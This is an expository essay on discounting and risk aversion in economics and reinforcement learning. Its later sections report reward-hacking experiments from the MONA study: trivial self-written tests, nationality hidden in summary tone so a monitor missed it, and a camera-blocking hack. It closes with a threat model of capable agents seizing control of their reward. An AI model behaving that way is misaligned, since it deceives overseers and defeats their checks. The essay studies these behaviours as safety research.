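Suppose u is concave, γ is 1, and the agent will receive $100 this year and nothing next year. An extra dollar would be worth more to it next year than this year, so it would prefer $50 in each year, although neither plan involves any risk. The concavity of u also makes it prefer a sure $50 to a coin flip for $100 or nothing.

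Economists measure the willingness to shift consumption over time by the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. This is the percentage by which later consumption rises relative to earlier consumption when later consumption becomes 1% cheaper. They often measure caution by relative risk aversion, which is absolute risk aversion multiplied by wealth. *Consumption and Investment in Incomplete Markets with Epstein-Zin Preferences in Infinite Horizon* (2026) points out that a single parameter sets both when relative risk aversion is constant. The elasticity is then the inverse of relative risk aversion, so an agent with a relative risk aversion of 5 must have an elasticity of 0.2.

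People do not seem to fit this pattern. Traeger (2012), in *Once Upon a Time Preference*, cites models of financial markets that estimate risk aversion separately from aversion to uneven consumption over time. In these estimates, the elasticity is about 1.5, and people are more averse to risk than to uneven consumption.

The formula also leaves out how the risks in different years are connected. Suppose an agent will earn either $100 or nothing in each of the next ten years. Under one contract, a single coin flip decides the income for all ten years. Under another, a new flip decides it each year. The chance of earning nothing for all ten years is one half under the first contract and 1 in 1,024 under the second. An agent that adds up discounted utilities is still indifferent between them, whatever its u and γ, because both contracts offer a 50% chance of $100 in each year.

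An agent with concave utility over its total income does distinguish the ten fresh flips from the single flip. With CARA utility and α = 0.01, it values the ten flips at $380, or $38 each, and the single flip at $69.

A designer can therefore apply a concave curve either to each reward or to the return, and the two agents will behave differently. The table gives the expected utility of four two-year incomes under each design, with the same CARA curve and no discounting.

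| Income | Curve applied to each year's reward | Curve applied to the two-year total |
|---|---|---|
| $50 in each year | 0.787 | 0.632 |
| $100, then nothing | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| A fresh flip each year for $100 or nothing | 0.632 | 0.532 |
| One flip for $100 in both years or nothing in both | 0.632 | 0.432 |

The first agent wants a steady income and values the last three rows equally. This design suits an agent that has to cover each year's expenses from that year's income. The second agent does not care when the money comes, but it dislikes any chance of a low total. An agent that manages a fund and is judged only on the final balance should use this second design.

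Traeger isolates the second kind of caution with an example about holidays. Someone is indifferent between a two-year job with a short vacation each year and one with a long vacation in the first year and none in the second. A third option is a coin flip between a long vacation followed by a short one, and a short vacation followed by none. The flip has the same expected total utility as either job, so discounted expected utility implies that the person is indifferent between the flip and the jobs. Anyone who prefers the jobs is averse to risk in total utility, which Traeger calls intertemporal risk aversion. Traeger has presented this condition to several dozen audiences of economists and says that no axiom has won more agreement from them.

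### Kreps–Porteus and Epstein–Zin preferences

In 1978 the economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus described gambles by both their probabilities and when the agent learns the results. Their agent evaluates a plan backwards from the end. At each date it reduces the uncertain future to a single value, then combines that value with what it consumes now. Because these steps are separate, the first can have a parameter for risk and the second a parameter for delay.

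Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin published the best-known version in 1989. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) lists asset pricing, monetary policy, climate policy and pension plans among its uses. In the form that *The Endogenous Grid Method for Epstein-Zin Preferences* (2026) gives, with some letters changed, the value V of consuming c now and facing an uncertain value V′ next period is

V = [(1 − γ)·c^(1−η) + γ·m^(1−η)]^(1/(1−η)), where m = (E[V′^(1−θ)])^(1/(1−θ))

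Here m is the certainty equivalent of the future, and θ is the relative risk aversion that determines it. The parameter η measures the agent's dislike of uneven consumption over time, and 1/η is its elasticity of intertemporal substitution. If θ = η, the agent makes the same choices as under discounted expected utility.

Suppose two periods count equally, θ is 2 and η is ½. The agent finds a sure $50 followed by a sure $150 as good as a sure $93 in each period. It finds a coin flip between $50 in both periods and $150 in both periods as good as a sure $75 in each period. An agent with a single parameter has to value both options at $75 per period if the parameter is 2, or at $93 if it is ½.

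Separating attitudes to risk and to delay can be useful in climate policy. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that a planner may be quite willing to shift consumption between generations but very averse to a small chance of disaster. The separation changes the best carbon tax only if the model includes risk, but the change can then be large.

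As a side effect of this separation, the agent may care when it gets news it cannot use. Suppose the agent will consume $100 now and either $50 or $150 next period, depending on a coin flip. Nothing it does can change these amounts. The formula gives a value of $91.7 if the coin lands before the first period and $87.1 if it lands afterwards. The agent would give up about 5% of its consumption in both periods to hear the result early. In general, an agent with these preferences wants early news if θ is greater than η and late news if θ is smaller.

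### Does the separation rule out impatience?

Traeger thinks a rational agent should not pay for useless information, and uses this to argue against pure time preference, the practice of giving later utility less weight merely because it is later. Traeger keeps the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and adds three main conditions: the agent is averse to risk in total utility, ranks gambles next year the same way it would rank them today, and does not care when it hears news it cannot use. Traeger proves that such an agent's γ must equal 1.

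Suppose a coin flip will determine the agent's consumption in ten years, and the flip can take place today or next year. The utilities are larger when the agent evaluates them next year, because it then discounts them over nine years instead of ten. An agent with the same absolute risk aversion at both dates would therefore dislike the later flip more and would prefer to have the coin flipped today. It can avoid this preference only if its risk aversion shrinks by a factor of γ every year, but then it ranks gambles differently next year than it does today. The conflict disappears if γ is 1, or if the agent is neutral to risk in total utility. Discounted expected utility assumes that neutrality, so economists who use it can discount without this problem.

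The remaining agent adds up its utilities without discounting and applies a CARA curve to the total. It may still give the future less weight, because the future is uncertain. Suppose its utility is linear in dollars within each year, α is 0.01, and the risks in different years are independent. A sure $50 this year counts as $50, while next year's coin flip for $100 or nothing counts as $38. An observer might mistake this for a discount factor of 0.76. But if next year's income were certain, this agent would count it in full, whereas an impatient agent would still discount it.

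Traeger applies this to a dispute about climate change. The economist Nicholas Stern used almost no pure time preference and got a social cost of carbon ten times as high as William Nordhaus's estimates. Traeger's agent would have no pure time preference, and it would place extra value on cutting emissions because a more stable climate makes the future less uncertain. It might therefore recommend even deeper cuts than Stern did.

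The proof is a strong argument against combining impatience with all three conditions, but a designer can still choose which condition to drop. Epstein and Zin's approach drops indifference to useless news. For an artificial agent with a fixed lifetime, it may do less harm to drop the second condition and let the agent's caution change with its age. An agent that runs forever has another problem, because its undiscounted total may be infinite. Traeger replies that the effects of any action eventually become too uncertain to plan for, so a finite horizon is enough.

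The chance of being shut down remains a good reason to discount, because it is not pure time preference, but a risk-averse agent has to treat it as a risk. For a risk-neutral agent, a γ of 0.9 is equivalent to a 10% chance of shutdown at each step. Huang (2025), in *The role of mixed discounting in risk-averse sequential decision-making*, shows that this equivalence fails when utility is curved. For example, suppose a CARA agent with α = 0.01 is due $100 in one step. If the agent discounts the payment, it values it the same as a sure $90. If the agent instead treats shutdown as a risk, it has a 90% chance of $100, which it values at $84.

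Huang and two co-authors compared the two accounts using data from an earlier experiment on people's choices about risk and delay. A model with both discounting and a chance of interruption fitted 10 of the 32 risk-averse participants significantly better than a model with discounting alone. That number rose to 26 when the researchers assumed that participants could borrow at very low interest, an assumption that limits how much discounting alone can explain.

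### Learning the whole distribution of returns

*Deep Learning for Dynamic Programming with Recursive Utility Using First-order Conditions* (2026) shows that neural networks can solve saving problems with Epstein–Zin preferences. Reinforcement learning researchers have mostly used a different method, in which the agent learns the probabilities of its possible returns and then applies a risk measure to them.

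A standard agent estimates one number for each action, the expected return. That is too little information for most risk measures, since a sure $50 and a coin flip for $100 or nothing have the same expectation. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of returns instead. It relies on a version of the Bellman equation in which the two sides are distributions:

G(state, action) has the same distribution as R + γ · G(next state, next action)

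Here G is the random return and R is the random next reward. One common method represents each distribution by its quantiles. For each action, the network outputs perhaps 200 numbers. The first estimates the return that the agent has a 0.25% chance of falling below, the second estimates the return it has a 0.75% chance of falling below, and so on. In training, the agent adds the reward it just received to each discounted quantile for the next state, then moves its old estimates towards the results. An estimate of a low quantile moves further when it is too high than when it is too low, which keeps it near the bottom of the distribution.

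For the coin flip, half the numbers should end up near $0 and half near $100. An agent can calculate any of the risk measures from these numbers, so agents with different attitudes to risk can use the same network. An agent that learns the distribution can still choose the action with the highest average, so learning it does not make the agent cautious.

### Carrying the past into the present

An agent that reapplied its risk measure to the remaining return at every step would abandon its plans, for the reasons given in the previous section. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) avoid this by giving the agent one fixed objective, which is to get the best score for the total discounted return as seen from the first step. Their method works with any discount function that never rises and with a wide range of risk measures.

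The agent's state includes a running total of the discounted rewards so far, called the stock. After each reward, the agent converts the stock into the units of the next step. Suppose it earns $40 at the first step, and rewards at the second step have a weight of one half. The stock becomes $80, because $80 at the second step counts the same as $40 at the first. The agent can then recover the original objective at any time by adding the stock to the distribution of future returns and multiplying by the current discount weight.

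The policy also depends on the time step. Under hyperbolic discounting, a one-step delay reduces a reward's weight by a smaller fraction at later time steps, so the best action in the same state may change.

The agent finds its policy by backward induction. It starts at the final step, where nothing remains to be earned. One step earlier, for every possible combination of state and stock, it chooses the action that gives the best score for the total and records the resulting distribution of returns. It repeats this for each earlier step, back to the start. Moghimi and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is the best available if the number of steps is finite and known and the objective never ranks one mixture of outcomes below another when each of its parts is at least as good as the matching part of the other.

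Conditional value at risk needs one more search, for the best target for the shortfall penalty described in the previous section. The method represents each target as a negative starting stock, so a target of $100 becomes a stock of −$100.

Exact backward induction is practical only for small problems. For larger ones, a neural network estimates the quantiles from the state, the time and the stock.

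### Six agents on one grid

Moghimi and colleagues use a small grid to show how the two attitudes interact. An agent starts in a corner and can move only up or right. Six exits lie along the diagonal. The agent cannot wait, so its only real decision is which exit to head for. Each exit gives either a certain payoff or one of two equally likely payoffs.

| Exit | Moves | Payoffs | Exponential weight, γ = 0.8 | Hyperbolic weight, k = 1 |
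|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 40 or 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 70 or 0 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 6 | 40 or 10 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 8 | 20 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 10 | 70 or 20 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 12 | 40 or 30 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Six agents result from combining the two discount functions with three attitudes to risk: neutrality, the entropic risk measure with α = 0.5, and the same measure with α = 1.5. All six agents choose different exits. The scores are in brackets.

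| Attitude to risk | Exponential discounting | Hyperbolic discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Exit 2 (17.9) | Exit 1 (10.0) |
| Entropic, α = 0.5 | Exit 3 (4.6) | Exit 5 (3.2) |
| Entropic, α = 1.5 | Exit 4 (4.2) | Exit 6 (2.8) |

The risk-neutral agents multiply the average payoff by the weight. Continuing from exit 1 to exit 2 raises the average payoff from 20 to 35. The extra moves reduce the exponential agent's weight by 36%, so it continues to exit 2, but they halve the hyperbolic agent's weight, so it stops at exit 1.

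The risk-averse agents score each exit by its guaranteed payoff, after discounting, plus an amount for the chance of more. Under the entropic measure, an even chance of more adds at most log(2)/α, however large the prize. That limit is about 1.39 for the moderately cautious agent (α = 0.5) and 0.46 for the very cautious one (α = 1.5), so both give low scores to exits 1 and 2, which guarantee nothing. Under exponential discounting, exit 3 guarantees 3.3 and exit 4 guarantees 4.2. The chance of more raises exit 3's score above exit 4's for the moderately cautious agent but not for the very cautious one.

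Switching from exponential to hyperbolic discounting makes both cautious agents go further. Between exits 4 and 6, hyperbolic discounting reduces a reward's weight by a third, while exponential discounting reduces it by 59%. The very cautious hyperbolic agent therefore continues to exit 6, where the worst payoff is 30. The same switch makes the risk-neutral agent stop earlier, so whether hyperbolic discounting makes an agent more patient here depends on its attitude to risk.

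An agent that averages only the worst 10% of outcomes values exits 4 and 6 equally under hyperbolic discounting. Both guarantee 2.5, and the agent ignores the chance of 40 at exit 6. Such ties are a practical problem in training because the agent gets no signal about which action is better.

The payoffs were chosen to stop impatience and caution from favouring the same exits. In a second experiment, the attitude to risk largely overrides the attitude to delay. An investor starts with $100 and has 30 periods. One goal costs $100 at the halfway point, and another, worth twice as much to the investor, costs $150 at the end. A risk-neutral agent with a γ of 0.99 bought the early goal in 28% of simulations and the late one in 70%. With hyperbolic discounting, the figures were 44% and 59%. Agents that considered only the worst 10% of outcomes bought the early goal in 84% of simulations with hyperbolic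 discounting and 89% with none.

### The hyperbolic agent revisited

The hyperbolic agent that Fedus and colleagues built combines the values from several exponential discount factors with fixed weights, so it discounts at every step as if that step were the first. With k = 1, the agent always takes an immediate $1 over $1.10 one step later, even late in an episode, when it had originally planned to wait.

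Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, had already noted that a policy that ignores time cannot carry out such a plan. They derived the continuous-time equation that the best time-dependent policy satisfies and used a neural network to solve it. They also proved that ordinary hyperbolic discounting, 1/(1 + kt), gives an infinite total if rewards continue forever and stay above some positive amount. For the total to be finite, the discount weights must fall faster or the task must end.

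Moghimi and colleagues correct the earlier agent by changing the weights as time passes. At step t, they multiply the original weight on each discount factor γᵢ by γᵢᵗ, then rescale the weights to sum to 1. If an agent starts with equal weights on 0.5 and 0.99, 97% of the weight is on 0.99 after five steps. An agent unsure of its chance of surviving each step should revise its beliefs about that chance in the same way after surviving five steps.

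The two versions were compared on 50 Atari games, with three training runs per game. Both used ten discount factors and were risk-neutral, so the comparison tests only the treatment of time. The corrected agent scored higher in 39 games, with a mean improvement of 39.89% and a median of 18.14%.

Part of this advantage comes from knowing the time step. When the researchers gave the older design the time step and kept its weights fixed, the corrected agent still won in 33 games, but its mean improvement fell to 15.73% and its median to 8.02%. The corrected agent also beat an ordinary exponential agent with a γ of 0.99 in 40 games, although that agent did not receive the time step. The runs were a fifth of the standard length, left out several of the hardest games and measured clipped rewards. They are reasonable evidence that fixed weights worsen a hyperbolic agent's performance, and weaker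 evidence that hyperbolic discounting is better than exponential.

### Caution that fades

Discounting can gradually remove an agent's aversion to risk. Moghimi and colleagues prove that if an agent applies a smooth, increasing utility function to its total discounted return, its ranking of actions approaches that of a risk-neutral agent as time passes. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that the discount weights have a finite sum. This happens because later rewards add less and less to the total, and a smooth utility function is nearly straight over a small enough range.

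Discounting can quickly weaken an agent's risk aversion. Consider a CARA agent with α = 0.01 and γ = 0.9 that must choose between a sure $40 and a coin flip for $100 or nothing. At the first step, it values the flip at $38 and takes the $40. If the same choice comes two steps later, discounting reduces both options by 19%, and the agent behaves as if α were 0.0081. It then values the flip at just over $40 and gambles. After twenty steps, it values the flip at more than $48.

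Huang found the same effect in a problem about when to accept a payment, and it also follows from Traeger's argument. If an agent discounts, is averse to risk in total utility and will not pay for news it cannot use, its caution must shrink by a factor of γ each period. To keep a discounting agent cautious, a designer can apply the risk measure separately at each stage, but the agent may then pay to hear such news early.

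The effect of conditional value at risk fades differently, because its utility curve has a kink at the target and is flat above it. If rewards are positive, an agent that has passed its target is indifferent between all actions that keep it above the target. Moghimi and colleagues recommend giving a small weight to the average return so that the agent still has a reason to earn more.

### Training a language model on its worst outputs

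Developers can also use risk measures to train language models. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model learns to maximise its expected reward, so many good responses can make up for an occasional terrible one. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, instead used conditional value at risk, training the model to improve the average reward of its worst responses. Time preference matters little here because the reward arrives only when the text is complete.

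The researchers started with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text. In each round, the model completes a batch of prompts, a reward model scores the completions, and the training algorithm updates the model. The first rounds use the whole batch so that the model sees enough examples of success. Later rounds use only the lowest-scoring completions, and their share of the batch shrinks steadily until it reaches the chosen risk level. A penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point.

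In one task, the model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. In two others, it had to continue online text, some of it abusive, without being toxic. The table gives average scores on the most negative or toxic prompts. Higher scores are better.

| Training | Film reviews | Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | Toxic prompts (RealToxicityPrompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-2) | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
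| Fine-tuning on good examples | −2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| Standard RLHF | −1.16 | 1.69 | 2.56 |
| Risk-averse RLHF | −0.44 | 2.06 | 2.83 |

The improvement over standard RLHF is clearest in the two toxicity tasks. It is less certain on the film reviews because results varied so much between the three training runs. Risk-averse training also did better in a single run with GPT-J, a model about fifty times larger, scoring −1.11 against −1.51 for standard RLHF.

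The risk-averse models were slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive reviews, a rough test of fluency. Their perplexity (lower is better) rose from 44.3 to 47.4 with GPT-2 and from 22.1 to 23.0 with GPT-J. Training on a smaller share of the worst outputs raised both the reward and the perplexity. A high score also does not guarantee a sensible response. In one prompt, a reviewer described a film as awful and its plot as stupid, and the text ended at "The acting". The risk-averse model added "was fantastic and I loved", which earned a good score but contradicted the rest of the review.

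This kind of caution concerns the quality of the model's text. It gives no reason to expect that the model would take a sure $40 over a coin flip. Proposals to make AI systems risk-averse about money and other resources involve different training.

Chaudhary and colleagues also found that their method outperformed standard RLHF across all prompts, including the easy ones. Risk aversion alone cannot explain this, because a fully trained standard model would have the highest possible average reward. The standard model was evidently not fully trained, and concentrating on failures may have been a better way to learn.

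## Where do short-sighted and reckless behaviour come from?

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or work towards a reward of 10 that arrives in 100 steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the later reward is worth 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 3.7, so the agent works towards it. With a γ of 0.95, the later reward is worth only about 0.06, so the agent takes the 1. The agent's choice changes at a γ of about 0.977.

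The agent might take the 1 because it discounts steeply. It might also do so because it counts rewards over too few steps, its reward function omits the 10, it underestimates its chance of getting the 10, or it is about to run out of resources. Raising γ solves the problem only if steep discounting caused it.

### Five causes of the same choice

An agent that discounts steeply acts correctly by its own objective when it takes the reward of 1. If there is a fault, it is that the discount factor γ does not match what the designer wants. Even a patient designer would want the agent to take the 1 if the task had a 5% chance of ending at every step, because the agent would then have less than a 1% chance of reaching the 10.

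An agent with a truncated horizon counts rewards up to some step and ignores all later ones. Its planning program may search only 50 steps ahead, or its training episodes may have stopped after 50 steps, so that it never received any later reward. It mistakenly treats step 50 as the end of the task. A steep discounter with a γ of 0.95 would wait 100 steps for a reward of 170 rather than take 1 now, but an agent that counts only 50 steps would not wait that long for any reward.

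Sometimes the reward leaves out a consequence of the agent's actions. A sales agent may earn 1 for every sale, while its pushy selling drives customers away months later. If the designer never included the lost customers in the reward, the agent will sell pushily even with a γ of 1, and it will be maximising its reward correctly. An incomplete state has a similar effect, because an agent that cannot observe how annoyed a customer is cannot learn when to hold back.

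An agent may also misjudge probabilities. If it believes the 10 has only a 5% chance of arriving, it values the 10 at 0.5 even without any time discounting. This is a factual mistake if the true chance is higher.

An agent with a wrong belief about its actions can behave exactly like one with a low γ. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) prove in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that lowering γ ranks all policies in the same order as keeping γ higher and assuming that actions sometimes have no effect. For example, an agent with a γ of 0.95 makes the same choices as one with a γ of 0.99 that thinks every action has an 81% chance of leaving it in the same state. An observer has to check what each agent predicts will happen next to tell them apart.

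Finally, an agent may be short of resources. Suppose its battery lasts 50 steps and only the option that gives a reward of 1 recharges it. The agent correctly takes the 1 because it would never reach the 10 otherwise.

Four changes to the original choice distinguish these causes. The table shows what an agent affected by only one cause would do after each change.

| Cause | Later reward raised to 200 | Reward of 10 moved to step 10 | Agent learns the true odds | Agent gets ample resources |
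|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep discounting (γ = 0.95) | Waits | Waits | Takes the 1 | Takes the 1 |
| Truncated horizon (50 steps) | Takes the 1 | Waits | Takes the 1 | Takes the 1 |
| Later reward missing from the objective | Takes the 1 | Takes the 1 | Takes the 1 | Takes the 1 |
| Misjudged probability (5%) | Waits | Takes the 1 | Waits | Takes the 1 |
| Scarce resources (50 steps' worth) | Takes the 1 | Waits | Takes the 1 | Waits |

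If none of these changes makes a difference, the designer should check whether the reward includes the later consequence. The tests work best on an agent that plans afresh from a description of its options. A neural network with a fixed policy may need retraining after each change. Real agents can have several of these problems at once. A naive procrastinator can also look short-sighted even though the plans it makes in advance are patient.

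Short-sighted behaviour is not always reckless. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) includes a task in which an agent must walk near a cliff in the wind to reach a goal. Lowering the discount factor γ made the best route longer and safer, because the goal was far away and the penalty for falling was close. An observer could easily mistake this short-sighted agent for a cautious one.

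### Why do designers train with a low γ?

Designers often lower γ to make learning easier. To explain why this works, Jiang and colleagues distinguish the evaluation discount factor, which defines how good a policy is, from the guidance discount factor, which the agent uses to plan.

A short planning horizon can help because an agent usually has to estimate from limited experience how likely each action is to lead to each state. Planning far ahead relies on many of these estimates, so the agent may exploit accidents in the data, a problem statisticians call overfitting.

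Jiang and colleagues show that a low γ limits overfitting by reducing the number of policies the agent might choose. They fix the rewards and let the transition probabilities vary. If γ is 0 and no rewards tie, only one policy can be best, the one that takes the highest immediate reward in each state. Raising γ never removes a policy from the set that can be best, and it usually adds some. With 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 policies can be best when γ is close enough to 1.

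They also derive an upper limit on how much value the agent loses by planning with the guidance factor γ and estimated probabilities. One part of the limit comes from looking less far ahead than the evaluation factor γₑ requires. It is proportional to

(γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ))

and disappears when γ equals γₑ. The other part comes from errors in the estimated probabilities. It grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − γ)², which is 25 times as large at 0.99 as at 0.95, and shrinks as the agent gathers data. The best compromise is therefore often a γ below γₑ, and it rises with more data. Jiang and colleagues confirmed this pattern on 1,000 randomly generated problems with an evaluation factor of 0.99.

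Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, reached a similar conclusion for agents that learn values directly, without first estimating the transition probabilities. For a standard family of learning methods, they proved that lowering γ has the same effect as keeping it high and adding a penalty on large value estimates, provided the designer also rescales the rewards and the learning rate. The penalty is λ times the square of the estimate, where

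λ = (γₑ − γ) / (2γ)

Going from 0.99 to 0.95 gives a λ of about 0.02. The penalty discourages the agent from trusting extreme estimates based on little evidence.

In experiments on small grids, an ordinary penalty on the size of the learned parameters worked about as well as a lower γ. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) likewise found that more random exploration and simpler policies gave the same kind of trade-off as a lower γ. None of these alternatives changes how much the agent values future rewards.

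Amit and colleagues found that lowering γ helped most when experience was limited, covered the states evenly, and came from an environment that takes an agent a long time to explore. On simulated robots scored by undiscounted return, γ values around 0.99 worked best with 200,000 steps of experience, and lower values generally worked better with fewer steps.

Later work has mostly refined this account. *POMRL* (2022) finds that the best horizon also lengthens when the agent starts with better prior knowledge of its environment. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) concludes that a shorter horizon may be especially useful when the agent can observe only part of the state.

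But a low γ does not always help. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), agents learned to adjust the settings of a search algorithm. With one way of scaling the reward, γ values of 0.9998 and 1 were among the most reliable on three of four problem sizes, although high values also made learning less stable. In the windy-cliff task, *Stochastic Resetting* found that changing γ altered the best route without speeding up learning.

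A designer can start with a low γ and raise it as the agent gains experience. Amit and colleagues note that OpenAI used such a schedule for OpenAI Five, its system for playing the video game Dota 2.

### Cautious and reckless under scarcity

A shortage of resources can make an agent more cautious or more willing to take risks. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study an agent that starts with a budget. Every reward adds to or subtracts from the budget, and the task ends if the budget reaches zero. The agent maximises its expected total reward over a fixed number of rounds, without discounting, so the objective itself favours neither caution nor risk.

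The value of taking action a with budget b is

q(b, a) = E[max(−b, R)] + Σ P(b′) · v(b′), summed over budgets b′ above zero

where R is the immediate reward, P(b′) is the probability that the action leaves a budget of b′, and v(b′) is the value of continuing with it. The first term limits the agent's losses to its budget, so it encourages gambling. Economists call this limited liability. The second term counts later rewards only if the agent survives to earn them, so it encourages caution.

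In the paper's main example, an AI assistant talks to a user. The budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction, and the user leaves when it runs out. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extremely detailed one.

| Action | Possible rewards | Expected reward | Expected reward with losses limited to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
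| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extremely detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

With a budget of 10 and one round left, the assistant gives the extremely detailed answer. This answer might make the user very dissatisfied, but a loss of 100 is no worse for the assistant than a loss of 10, because either would use up its budget.

With the same budget and a long conversation ahead, the assistant asks for more detail. As a rough calculation, suppose surviving this round is worth V in later rewards. Asking is worth 1 + V and giving the detailed answer is worth 9 + 0.95V, so asking is better when V exceeds 160. In the full calculation, a good answer also increases the budget, which makes later rounds safer. Jarne Ornia and colleagues find that the assistant stops choosing the risky answer between 100 and 200 rounds.

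If the budget is large enough to absorb any run of losses, the assistant gives the moderate answer, which has the highest expected reward. The same objective produces risk-neutral, cautious or reckless behaviour, depending on the budget and the time left.

This becomes a problem when the agent acts for someone else, its principal, who bears the losses that the agent escapes. In the last round, the principal expects 7 from a moderate answer but only 4.5 from the detailed one. Making the penalty for a very dissatisfied user ten times as large does not help, because the assistant still loses only its budget of 10.

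Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that a designer can steer the agent away from a bad outcome by raising the rewards for a safe action's outcomes, if the safe and risky actions have no outcomes in common. Here the designer could raise the reward for a neutral user from 1 to more than 9. The assistant would then ask for more detail, which avoids the disaster but gives the principal less than a moderate answer would. If the designer can measure the whole loss by the end of training, it is simpler to penalize the agent for all of it, even after the agent's budget runs out.

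The agent's horizon can also be shorter than its principal's. An assistant that plans for only one conversation may gamble near the end of it, even though the principal wants the user to come back. The assistant can also be too cautious, because a principal who can easily start another conversation has less reason than the assistant to protect this one.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave language models a choice between a sure $1 and a coin flip that wins or loses $10. The models started with $1, and the game ended if they ran out of money. If an agent can lose only what it has, the flip is the better first choice in a three-round game, with an expected total gain of about $5.88, compared with $5.50 for taking the sure dollar first. Three reasoning models from early 2025, which work through a problem before answering, chose the flip when told to think as long as they needed. They chose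 the sure dollar when told to think little, as did two models without such reasoning. All five chose the sure dollar when the game had ten rounds.

A few prompts cannot establish how often models behave this way. The prompt also told them to maximise expected returns, so the reasoning models that took the flip were following instructions well. The mathematical results are firmer, but they assume one resource, known probabilities and a perfectly rational agent.

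### Short horizons as a safeguard

A designer may want an agent to be short-sighted in order to prevent some kinds of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want. Some hacks take several steps, such as weakening a test and then passing it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes preventing these multi-step hacks by removing the agent's incentive to prepare for later rewards.

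Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it, so it reinforces weakening a test if passing the test is rewarded later. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) gives each action credit only for its own reward, which amounts to setting γ to 0. An overseer (a person or another AI system) adds an approval score for how useful the action seems for the future. In the opening example, the agent would begin working towards the 10 if the overseer gave the first step an approval score above 1.

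The overseer must judge the action without seeing how it turns out. The agent therefore learns plans whose steps make sense to the overseer, and gains nothing from a secret plan whose benefits come later. The agent still has an incentive to make an action look better than it is.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its poor code could pass. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on separate, more thorough tests.

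In the second setting, a language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the finances of a Welsh applicant favourably and the identical finances of an English one with suspicion. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not catch this. When the model was trained with MONA, its decisions did not depend on nationality.

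The third setting was a grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. Using the original experiment's released data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that ordinary training produced this hack in 91.5% of cases. MONA never produced it, and the MONA agent did what the designers intended 99.9% of the time.

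These results show that a short horizon can remove an incentive to hack even if no one detects the hack. But this protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries, and the hack returned. If approval reproduces the rewards that follow an action, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

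MONA also cannot prevent a hack that takes only one step. For example, the programming agent could write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. A designer can choose smaller steps that are easier to judge, but the overseer then has to approve more of them.

The main drawback of MONA is that the agent cannot learn good plans that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could teach such a move. In early 2025 they recommended more monitoring for existing systems and proposed MONA mainly for future systems whose plans people could not reliably evaluate.

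Heath tried to replace the perfect overseer in the camera task with one that learns from examples. The best version produced no hacking, but the agent did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. The agent trained for at most a few thousand steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that fails at almost everything has little chance to hack, so this result does not show that learned approval is safe.

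Another objection, which Farquhar and colleagues cite from Richard Ngo, is that training with a short horizon may still produce a system that pursues longer-term goals. They accept that MONA only removes an incentive from training. A language model may already have learned to plan ahead from its training text, just as a model trained to predict one word at a time can write a coherent paragraph.

### Long-term planners and the pursuit of power

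The case for limiting horizons is strongest for agents that can plan better than people. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a highly capable agent trained to maximise a reward that people can withhold. If the agent plans far enough ahead, it can foresee that they may withhold it. If it also has the opportunity to take control of the reward, doing so would serve its objective better than continuing to please them.

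The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* argues that an agent that receives its reward through a camera could always use more energy to protect the camera, so a sufficiently powerful one might leave none for people.

A shorter horizon weakens this incentive. Suppose an agent must give up a reward of 1 now and prepare for 100 steps to gain control, which then brings a reward of 10. As in the opening example, this may be worthwhile at a γ of 0.99 but not at 0.95.

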